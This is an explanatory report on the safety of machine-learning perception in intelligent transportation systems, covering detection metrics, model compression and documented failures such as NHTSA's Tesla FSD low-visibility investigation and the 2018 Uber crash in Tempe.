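# Safety and reliability of machine-learning perception in intelligent transportation systems, and how compressed models change its errors

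## What does learned perception do in transport, and why are its networks compressed?

Intelligent transportation systems use sensors, computers and communication links to manage traffic and prevent collisions. Many depend on machine-learning perception, in which a neural network uses sensor data to identify and locate nearby objects. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. The sensors are mainly cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. These networks have to run on the limited hardware in a car, train or kerbside cabinet, so engineers usually compress them. A compressed network does not give exactly the same answers as the original, which matters when a brake or traffic signal depends on them.

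### Who acts on the output

The most widespread use in cars is automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent. It is standard on almost all light vehicles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, release of 24 November 2026). The systems typically detect pedestrians as well as cars, according to IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026). NHTSA cites their weaker performance at high speed and in low light as its reason for proposing to move the deadline for a stricter standard from 2029 to 2031.

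With driver assistance of this kind, the human is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", in the words of SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels of automation (quoted in PAVE, *Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a limited service area, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the passenger's role as "system drives, you ride". Waymo's driverless taxis were open to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). State regulator data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). If emergency braking fails to detect a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still stop, but in a driverless taxi no one on board is responsible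 for doing so.

Roadside sensors are fixed and view traffic from above. *CLIFE* (Bang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at 12 signalised junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where cameras and LiDAR units on poles track pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and wheelchair users. Other safety applications can use these tracks, but automatic alerts are future work. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) proposes a cabinet computer that changes signal timing, switches on warning displays and sends messages to connected vehicles and phones, so a machine or a warned road user acts on the output. Cameras that detect stopped vehicles or record offences usually feed a control room or an enforcement office, where a person can look at the image before acting.

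Railways put cameras on trains and at level crossings. Staff have traditionally done much of the watching at crossings, according to a survey by Yan and Bengtsson (2026), *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, and operators want networks to take over part of that work. The first difficulty is defining an obstacle. People, animals, cars and fallen rocks count, but a detector that stops a train for a newspaper, a cardboard box or an umbrella with nobody holding it has made an error. Under Swedish draft rules, the system should reliably detect a human-sized object and disregard paper and snow.

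On trams, learned perception can warn the driver of hazards. *RailSafeNet* (Valach and Gruber, 2025) finds the rails in video from a single camera, uses their known spacing of 1,435 mm for scale, and grades the risk from nearby people and objects by their distance from the track. On driverless trains, perception has to take over the driver's task of detecting obstacles, which Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, call the hardest of the driver's functions to replace. They found few published figures on how well human drivers do it, so they released 711 measurements of reaction time and distance to the obstacle from controlled experiments.

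### One pedestrian, from camera to signal

*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) divides an automated vehicle into sensing, perception and control, and a junction can be divided the same way. For example, *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (Aly and ElAarag, 2026) describes a design for traffic signals that give slow walkers, such as an elderly man, more time to cross.

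A camera films an elderly man at 30 frames per second. A detector, here a network from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, processes each whole frame in one pass. It outputs boxes around the objects it finds, each with a class, such as "elderly", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detection differs from classification, which gives a single label to an image or object, and from semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel without separating one person from the next.

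The software then applies a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the man, half in shadow, gets a box with a score of 0.42, the software discards the box. Later stages of the system therefore receive no detection of him, even though the network responded to him.

A tracker then links the surviving boxes from frame to frame, so that each person keeps the same identity despite missed detections. Aly and ElAarag's software stops tracking a pedestrian only after ten consecutive frames, a third of a second, without a detection. In the last stage, the signal controller adds three seconds, at most twice, when fewer than four seconds of crossing time remain and a vulnerable pedestrian is present. It does this only for children, elderly people and people with disabilities, so if the detector had found the man but labelled him an ordinary adult, he would have got no extra time.

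In a car, the tracks go to a planner, which also needs the man's speed and direction of travel. The planner chooses a path and speed, and passes targets to the steering and brakes.

Aly and ElAarag tested their design in simulation. In 10,000 simulated crossings, the share of pedestrians still on the road when the signal expired fell from 9.10% to 2.60%, although the simulated detector missed the pedestrian in 26% of frames. The design tolerates these misses largely because the tracker keeps following a pedestrian through missed frames and because the simulation treats each frame's miss as independent. At 26% per frame, ten independent misses in a row would occur about once in 700,000 tries. Real misses cluster, because a pedestrian hidden by a lorry in one frame is usually still hidden in the next, and Aly and ElAarag list such occlusion among the things their simulation leaves out.

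A second sensor can fill some of these gaps. Bang and colleagues match camera boxes to LiDAR detections and also keep unmatched detections from either sensor, so LiDAR can keep tracking a pedestrian whom a lorry hides from the camera. Combining the two gave the best tracking scores in sunny and cloudy weather at their main test junction. In light rain, LiDAR alone scored 70.1 on a standard tracking measure and the combination scored 65.8, so adding the camera also added errors.

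### Counting the errors

Evaluators compare the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn or checked by hand, and count a detection as correct if the two overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5. A pedestrian without a matching box is a missed detection and a box without a matching pedestrian is a false alarm, so a badly placed box around a real person counts as both.

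Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. The counts below are invented, but the recall in the first column matches the 0.74 that Aly and ElAarag fed into their simulation.

| | Low confidence threshold | High confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrians | 100 | 100 |
| Boxes reported | 90 | 64 |
| Correct detections | 74 | 60 |
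| Missed detections | 26 | 40 |
| False alarms | 16 | 4 |
| Recall | 74/100 = 0.74 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| Precision | 74/90 = 0.82 | 60/64 = 0.94 |

Both columns describe the same network. Raising the threshold removed twelve false alarms but made the network miss fourteen more pedestrians. Recall or precision therefore means little unless the other measure and the threshold are also reported.

Mean average precision (mAP) is meant to avoid this problem. For each class, evaluators sweep the threshold, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve as the average precision (AP). With *n* classes, mAP = (AP₁ + … + APₙ)/*n*. mAP@0.5 accepts a detection if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 0.5, while mAP@0.5:0.95 averages over ten overlap limits from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. The two measures can rank models differently. Aly and ElAarag chose YOLOv12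 because it had the higher mAP@0.5, 0.756 against 0.741 for YOLOv11, but YOLOv11 had the higher mAP@0.5:0.95, 0.509 against 0.502.

People often misread mAP as the share of objects found. Aly and ElAarag list their mAP of 0.756 as a "detection rate" among the system's parameters, though the simulation uses recall to generate misses. Averaging over classes can also hide a weak class. For Bang and colleagues' detector, AP ranged from 0.88 for cars to 0.73 for scooter riders. A deployed system runs at one threshold, while mAP summarizes performance across all of them.

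*Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (Karjol and Hanna, 2026) defines "false alarm rate" as 1 − precision, the fraction of reports that are wrong, which would be 0.18 in the first column. A driver would care more about false alarms per hour, which this measure does not give.

### Why engineers compress the networks

Developers train these networks on servers with far more computing power than a vehicle or kerbside cabinet can hold. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, lists hardware, model size, running time and energy as limits on real-time use.

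Computing capacity is limited at Bang and colleagues' junctions. Each computer is an Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, an embedded board that draws between 40 and 130 watts. It detects and tracks at 34.1 frames per second with one camera stream and at 10.4 per stream with five, which is enough for two junctions and one spare camera. With a sixth stream the rate falls to 8.8, below the LiDAR's ten updates a second. The older AGX Orin board runs a single stream at only 14.2 frames per second.

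Memory is the easiest saving to calculate. Karjol and Hanna's larger detector has 43.7 million parameters, which take up about 175 megabytes at 32 bits each and about 44 megabytes at 8 bits.

A vehicle moving at *v* metres per second covers *v* × *t* metres during a delay of *t* seconds. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, it travels 2.8 metres before the system can begin to respond at 50 km/h in a town, 5.4 metres at 60 mph (26.8 metres per second), and 8 metres at 90 mph, the highest speed at which the US braking standard requires systems to activate.

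The time saved can also be used to process higher-resolution images. When Bang and colleagues doubled the width and height of the input image from 640 to 1,280 pixels, the mAP@0.5:0.95 of their medium-sized detector, running with 16-bit numbers, rose from 0.657 to 0.779, because small and distant people cover more pixels. Its speed fell by about half, from 78.4 to 39.4 frames per second. With 32-bit numbers, the same detector scored slightly higher on the large images, at 0.782, but ran at 23.7 frames per second, too slow for a camera that records 30.

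The speeds were measured on the hardware in the cabinets, but the accuracy was measured on images recorded at two of the same junctions, partly with scripted scenes, so it is weak evidence of performance on an unfamiliar street. Converting to 16-bit floating point also reduces precision much less than converting to the 8-bit integers common elsewhere. The conversion saved about 17 milliseconds per frame, in which a vehicle at 60 mph travels less than half a metre. Whether that gain justifies any loss of accuracy depends on how the vehicle uses it.

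Engineers have three main ways to compress a network, and they often combine them.

Quantisation stores and computes a network's numbers in fewer bits, most often as 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). INT8 rounds each number to the nearest of at most 256 values, which introduces small errors throughout the network.

Pruning removes the weights, or groups of weights, that contribute least to the network's output. Removing scattered single weights saves time only on hardware that can skip the resulting zeros, while removing whole filters directly reduces the amount of computation.

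Distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger network's outputs as well as to learn from labelled examples. Karjol and Hanna, for instance, used their detector with 43.7 million parameters to train one with 11.2 million.

### Calibration and other words with two meanings

Engineers use "calibration" for two unrelated things, and both matter for compressed detectors. One is range calibration, a step in quantisation. Before converting a network, engineers run sample data through it to see how large its internal numbers get, then choose the range that the integers must cover. Karjol and Hanna used 1,024 driving images for this, which did not need labels.

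Confidence calibration concerns the scores on the boxes. If a detector is well calibrated in this sense, about 80% of the boxes it scores near 0.8 contain a real object. Houben and colleagues report that neural networks tend to overestimate their confidence, especially on data unlike their training set, and Yatbaz and colleagues describe methods that correct the scores afterwards without altering the network. Karjol and Hanna use "calibration" in both senses, and their evidence that distillation passes on "confidence calibration" is a rise in precision, which is a different quantity. Roadside engineers use the word in a third sense, more clearly called sensor alignment, as when Bang and colleagues "calibrate" a camera against a LiDAR unit so that both place a pedestrian at the same spot.

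"Precision" has the same problem, since hardware engineers also use it for the number of bits. Here, "number format" replaces that use, and "precision" means the share of reports that are real. The exception is "full-precision model", the established name for the network as trained, usually in FP32. The deployed model is the converted network that runs on the target hardware. Post-training quantisation converts a trained network without retraining it, whereas quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the network can adapt. With mixed number formats, engineers keep the most sensitive layers in floating point and convert the rest to integers.

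## How does learned perception fail on the road?

Benchmark scores measure a detector's errors but not their causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, cleaning the camera lens will not help a network recognize horse-drawn carts if its training data contained none.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) assign a hazard to each of five weaknesses of perception networks: poor generalisation beyond the training data, heavy computing demand, opaque reasoning, implausible outputs such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. For example, heavy computing demand can delay perception until it is too late to brake. Pruning is a common remedy, but they note that it typically reduces accuracy or robustness. Their risk ratings are expert judgements, not measured failure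 rates.

Crash files seldom show which weakness in the network caused an error. They more often show what triggered it, such as a blinded camera, an unfamiliar object, an object the network keeps reclassifying, a type of person the network recognizes poorly, or deliberate interference.

### Glare, fog and dust

Weather and low sun spoil the image before any network processes it. Bang and colleagues showed that roadside systems are also affected, using results from light rain in Chattanooga. For cars, the fullest public record comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla.

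Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. It relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar, whose waves pass through fog and dust far better than light does. It added a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

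In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles after four crashes in which a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). The scope grew to 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and investigators added six recent crashes that may be related (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The vehicle total is the estimated number of cars with FSD, not the number that failed.

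In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the warning came too late or not at all. NHTSA found that in each of these further crashes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". It is unclear whether this finding covers all nine crashes.

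In those crashes, one detector failed to report the car ahead, and another failed to report that the view was too poor to rely on. A driver can make up for a missed vehicle if the warning comes early enough. At 60 mph, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to look up and brake travels 40 metres before the car begins to slow, so an alert just before impact is almost useless.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, under the order that requires companies to report crashes involving driver assistance. The next day it began developing an update to the degradation detection system. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when the update had been released or which cars had it.

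Tesla estimates that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. The company does not expect that it would have influenced the other six. Tesla also told investors on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA cited that statement when it closed the preliminary evaluation, but still upgraded the case.

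The count of nine is also unreliable. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Even a complete count would not give a failure rate without the distance driven in fog or glare.

### What the regulator asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests that come close to specifying what an outsider would need to know. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear for itself, so ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition because wipers and headlights can deal with them. For each version of the system since 2020, Tesla must state the greatest distance at which that version can detect an object, and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear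 conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla must also report the successive intervals between the obscurity coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert, and the system disengaging.

Several of NHTSA's requests concern the degradation detector's threshold. The detector is a classifier that labels the view too poor above a set cut-off. A low cut-off causes nuisance warnings in harmless haze, while a high one delays warnings, similar to the trade-off between false alarms and missed pedestrians in object detection. NHTSA asks for the cut-offs, the counts of correct and wrong classifications, and the number of training examples that show fog, glare or dust. It also asks what Tesla did from April 2023 on to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased missed detections.

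Driver warnings matter as much as detection here. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers. It also asks whether public statements match what the system can do, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

In one request, NHTSA demands emails, test records and safety assessments related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. The letter does not reproduce the document's contents, and the title alone is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

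Tesla had until 12 August to reply. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes and the false-braking changes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). At that point the investigation was open and NHTSA had not decided on a recall. The investigation's status in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

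On the same day that it sent the 24 requests, NHTSA closed an older case about the opposite complaint, unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed it because it had found a low hazard to drivers. A false alarm would look like unexpected braking to a driver, but the agency's stated reason does not identify the cause, so the case cannot count as a documented perception error.

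### Objects that are rare in training

A network can miss an object in plain view if it rarely saw that kind of object in training. Kaican Li and colleagues tested this with *CODA* (2022), a collection of 1,500 real driving scenes that contain on average four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. They ran standard detectors, trained on large driving datasets, on these scenes, and the best reached a mean average recall of 12.8%. This measure averages recall over a range of overlap thresholds, so the low score means that the detectors missed most of the unusual objects or placed the boxes badly. The researchers picked the scenes for their difficulty, and the result does not predict how often a car meets such an object.

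A pedestrian's clothing can affect whether a car brakes for them. In January 2025 IIHS published track tests of three cars with pedestrian emergency braking. The researchers drove at 25 mph in the dark towards a crossing dummy in various outfits, some with reflective strips like those road workers wear. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run, while a Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Honda and the Mazda performed worse when the dummy wore reflective strips, which make a person easier for a human driver to see. The manufacturers do not publish how their detectors work, so the cause could be a lack of reflective clothing in the training data, overexposed camera images or something in the braking logic.

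### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, used the car's logs to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

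| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | First detection |
| 5.2 | Other (LiDAR) | Treated as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated as stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
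| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Car begins to slow and sounds an alert |

The sensors first detected a woman walking across the road when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph, which left ample room to stop. The failure came from how the software tied an object's motion history to its label. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the positions recorded under the old label and treated her as a new object that had not yet moved, although she was walking steadily. After another observation it could predict a path again, but it used the path typical of the label, and vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people walking across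 the road away from a crossing.

The car lost the last second before the crash because Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second after identifying an emergency, while the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. They added the delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's software drove. The operator was watching a video on a phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

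A score averaged over separate frames would barely reflect this fault, because in most frames the system had found an object in roughly the right place. The errors were in the object's class and in how that class changed from one moment to the next. Aly and ElAarag's traffic signal depends on labels in a similar way. The Tempe case belongs to the past in one respect, because it involved a development system whose designers could and should have kept the motion history. The general weakness remains wherever a later stage treats an uncertain label as a fact.

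### Children, darker skin and night

Pedestrian detectors miss some groups of people more often than others. In a 2023 study later revised as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from driving datasets, which they had labelled by hand for age, gender and skin tone. The proportion of children that the detectors missed was 20.14% higher than the proportion of adults, probably partly because children are shorter and cover fewer pixels at a given distance.

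The evidence on skin tone is more limited. In the 2023 version, the detectors' accuracy was 7.52% lower for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, and the gap widened in poor light. Only 3,513 people in the images had a label for skin tone, compared with 20,115 for age, because skin is often hidden by distance or clothing. The revised version emphasizes age and a gender gap that appears at night. The finding for children is therefore firm for these detectors and datasets, while the finding for skin tone is a reason to test a given product, though the 7.52% figure can't be assumed to apply to it.

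Night is the better-documented problem on real roads. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without pedestrian emergency braking. Cars with the system had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes overall, but she found no difference on dark roads without street lighting, where pedestrians most need it. Crash rates also depend on brakes and drivers, so the study can't isolate how much of the shortfall is due to the detector.

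### Deliberate attack

Attackers look for the same weaknesses that accidents reveal. Pavlitska and colleagues consider two kinds of attack. In one, an object or sticker misleads a detector, for example into reporting an empty road where there is a vehicle. In the other, an attacker adds manipulated images to the training set so that the network misbehaves in particular situations. The researchers rate both risks as high. They judge tampering with training data easy, while using a sticker requires someone to get close to the road. Patch attacks have been demonstrated on several kinds of driving perception, but this does not show that attacks happen in traffic, and none of the crashes in EA26002 or the Tempe case involved one.

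### Perception or planning?

A vehicle can detect everything around it and still crash if it mispredicts what another road user will do or chooses a bad path. US companies must describe the defect to NHTSA when they recall driverless cars, so these filings help show how much perception is to blame. The table lists recalls from the three years to the end of 2025 by Waymo, Amazon's Zoox, and Cruise, which has since stopped its robotaxi service.

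| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Stage at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | Car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, mistook the collision for a side impact, and dragged her while pulling over | Perception of the collision, then the choice to move |
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup, which a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle | Prediction |
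| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Car hit a utility pole in an alley; the software had assigned the pole a low damage score | Planning and mapping |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Not clear from the description |
| Zoox, May 2025 | 270 | Car misjudged how an approaching car would move | Prediction |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove past while the buses' lights were still flashing | Planning |

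Most of these recalls trace to prediction or planning. Cruise's is the clearest case of a perception error, though an unusual one, because the software misjudged a collision that had already happened. The barrier crashes may also come from perception errors, since chains are thin and produce few pixels or laser returns, but a planner that gave the barriers too little weight would cause the same crashes. Errors are also harder to assign to a single stage than the table suggests. Waymo's software presumably detected the towed pickup but mispredicted its motion from the direction it was facing, so an unusual scene can cause prediction errors as well as detection errors.

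Recalls also cover only the failures that companies and regulators found serious enough to correct. If the system misses a pedestrian but the tracker picks them up again half a second later, the miss does not appear in recall records. The number of recalls therefore does not measure how often perception fails.

The same ambiguity affects a second NHTSA investigation of Tesla, into cars that broke traffic rules with FSD engaged. Electrek (2026) reports that it began in October 2025 with 58 incidents, including cars that ran red lights and crossed into opposing lanes, and that the count had reached 80 by December. The investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), investigators set out to assess whether FSD can both "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings. A car that runs a red light may have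 missed the light or may have detected it and gone anyway, and a driver's complaint is not enough to determine which. Reported FSD failures at railway crossings are ambiguous in the same way. Senator Markey's office has published a letter urging NHTSA to investigate them, but the letter does not establish their cause.

### What the files leave out

Companies can keep much of the technical evidence from the public. In August 2025 Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire answer in the low-visibility case, so the file contains NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) instead. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. A false alarm, a planning fault or a driver's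 mistake could cause such a stop.

NHTSA's published documents on EA26002 do not state whether the network in the cars runs in INT8, 16-bit floating point or a mixture. The 24 requests cover hardware versions, software versions, thresholds and error counts, but not number format. The NTSB's account of Tempe and the recall descriptions above do not report the number format either.

The public evidence is therefore not enough to attribute any of these crashes to compression or to rule it out. The original network may also have given a weak score to a lead vehicle lost in glare. To find out, an investigator would have to run the recorded camera frames through both the full-precision and deployed models and compare their outputs, but only the manufacturer has both models.

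## Which perception errors are dangerous, and how is a failure rate measured?

Most of a detector's errors would not change how the vehicle drives. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran three detection systems on recorded scenes and calculated how hard the vehicle would have had to brake or steer because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors, depending on the test, fell below the level they call critical. In one error far above that level, a system missed a car in the vehicle's own lane for 38 labelled frames, about 19 seconds. To judge a detector's safety, engineers therefore need to identify the dangerous errors and estimate how often they occur.

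### What mAP leaves out

Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Averaging recall over classes does not fix this. In a test set of 10,000 cars and 1,000 pedestrians, a missed pedestrian lowers pedestrian recall by 0.1 percentage points and a missed car lowers car recall by 0.01, but only because the set has fewer pedestrians. A missed pedestrian lowers recall by the same amount whether they are in front of the car or on a pavement 50 metres away.

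Average precision also does not account for an object's direction or speed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a vehicle behind the car and driving the other way cannot directly cause a collision. Average precision still includes that vehicle like any other object in range.

In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches a junction and its detector misses one vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, but the paper's proposed safety score drops from 0.74 to 0.04. The researchers chose the scenario to make this point, so it shows that the two scores can diverge but not how often they do.

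A 3D detector places each box in space, so it can also get the distance wrong. If a truck is 20 metres ahead, a box that puts it at 22 metres and one that puts it at 18 can have the same overlap with the true box and the same position error. But a planner brakes too late if it uses the box at 22 metres, and a little early if it uses the one at 18.

### Weighting errors by danger

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores boxes by two criteria that reflect this difference. Seen from the car, the predicted box should cover the whole object, and its near side should be no farther away than the object's near side. The score multiplies the share of the object that the box covers in the image by a distance ratio. This ratio is the geometric mean of true distance divided by predicted distance, capped at 1, for the nearest point and the two outermost visible corners.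 The printed formula has a maximum where the paper's description requires a minimum. If the box covers the truck completely, the prediction of 22 metres scores about 0.91 and the prediction of 18 metres scores 1.

A box that is much too large and much too close also scores 1, though it would make the car brake unnecessarily. Liao and colleagues therefore average their score with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size and motion. nuScenes is a public collection of 1,000 labelled driving scenes.

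In earlier work they compared such scores with collision rates in closed-loop simulation, where the system's outputs steer the car and so change what it sees next. The correlation with collision rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for the combined safety score. The squared correlations imply that mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rate between detectors, and the combined score for about 86%. So mAP partly predicts safety, but a car whose detector has a higher mAP can still crash more often.

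Several benchmark gains shrank or reversed when Liao and colleagues rescored them:

- Of nine detector configurations tested on nuScenes, the camera-based PGD and the camera-and-LiDAR BEVFusion did well on the standard scores and less well on the safety score.
- At a junction near Munich, adding roadside LiDAR to a car's own LiDAR raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5, measured from the car's viewpoint. With a measure that penalises boxes placed too far away, the scores were 55.1 and 55.8, so almost the whole gain disappeared. The combined system tended to put objects slightly too far from the car.
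- SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the car's path, had a collision rate of 0.111% on nuScenes. After the researchers retrained it to care more about the near side of each object, the rate fell to 0.078%, while NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5. An engineer choosing by NDS would have kept the version that collided more.

The retraining weights each point of an object by (distance to the object's centre ÷ distance to the point)⁴. For a car that reaches from 8 to 12 metres away, the near edge counts about five times as much as the far edge. The collision rates are averages over ten training runs, but they are weaker evidence than a closed-loop test or a road trial, because nuScenes is recorded data and the planned path never affects the other traffic.

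Kaul and colleagues put the danger in physical units instead. If a car is closing at speed Δ*v* on an object at distance *R* and needs *t* seconds to react, the braking required to avoid it is

*a* = Δ*v*² / (2(*R* − Δ*v* × *t*)).

A car travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 2.1 m/s² to stop before a stationary car 50 metres ahead, which is a gentle stop. If the detector misses the stationary car for two more seconds, only 22 metres remain and the required braking rises to 5.3 m/s². Kaul and colleagues call anything from 4 m/s² critical and anything above 6 m/s² an emergency. For false alarms, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for an object that does not exist. One such object lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

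Fewer false alarms again came with more misses. For cars on nuScenes, BEVFusion produced 454 critical false alarms and 919 critical misses, while the LiDAR-only AB3DMOT produced 4,816 and 696. Every system ran at a confidence threshold of 0.1, which does not mean the same thing for different networks, so we can't tell from these figures which is safer. The counts are also too high because the filter that decides whether a collision is possible has no lane map. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find cases worth examining, but advise against using them to certify a system.

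### Frames, encounters and hours

Engineers quote failure rates per frame, per encounter or per hour. The per-frame rate is the share of images in which the detector misses an object. An encounter is one approach to one object, and it fails if the detector misses the object for long enough to cause a hazard. The hourly rate is the number of encounters per hour multiplied by the probability that an encounter fails. Benchmarks mostly measure errors per frame, while safety targets usually limit failures per hour.

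Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second, a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car stops in time unless the detector misses the pedestrian for a whole second. If the misses are independent, the probability of 30 in a row is 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, which is effectively zero. If the cause of a miss, such as a shadow or a parked van, lasts the full second, the detector misses the pedestrian in all 30 frames or none, and one encounter in ten fails.

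Real detectors fall somewhere between independent misses and fully correlated ones. If *q* is the probability that the detector misses a frame after missing the previous one, the chance of missing all 30 frames is 0.1 × *q*²⁹, and an average run of misses lasts 1/(1 − *q*) frames. Every row of the table assumes a per-frame recall of 0.90 and ten such encounters an hour.

| Average run of misses | Chance of missing all 30 frames | Failures at 10 encounters an hour |
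|---|---|---|
| About 1 frame (independent) | 10⁻³⁰ | Never in practice |
| 5 frames | 0.00015 | One in about 650 hours |
| 30 frames | 0.037 | One in about 3 hours |
| The whole second or nothing | 0.1 | One an hour |

A recall figure is therefore compatible with almost any hourly failure rate until someone measures how long the misses last.

*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows how treating successive missed detections as independent can mislead a tracker. In an example from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, a LiDAR detector missed a car for three time steps, probably because the car was distant and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Before the misses, the tracker's estimated probability that the car existed was 99.9%. If the tracker treats the misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, the estimate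 falls to 11% and it may drop a real car. If it allows for misses that persist, the estimate falls only to 87.5%. Allowing for persistent misses keeps the car in the tracker's memory but adds no information about where the car has gone.

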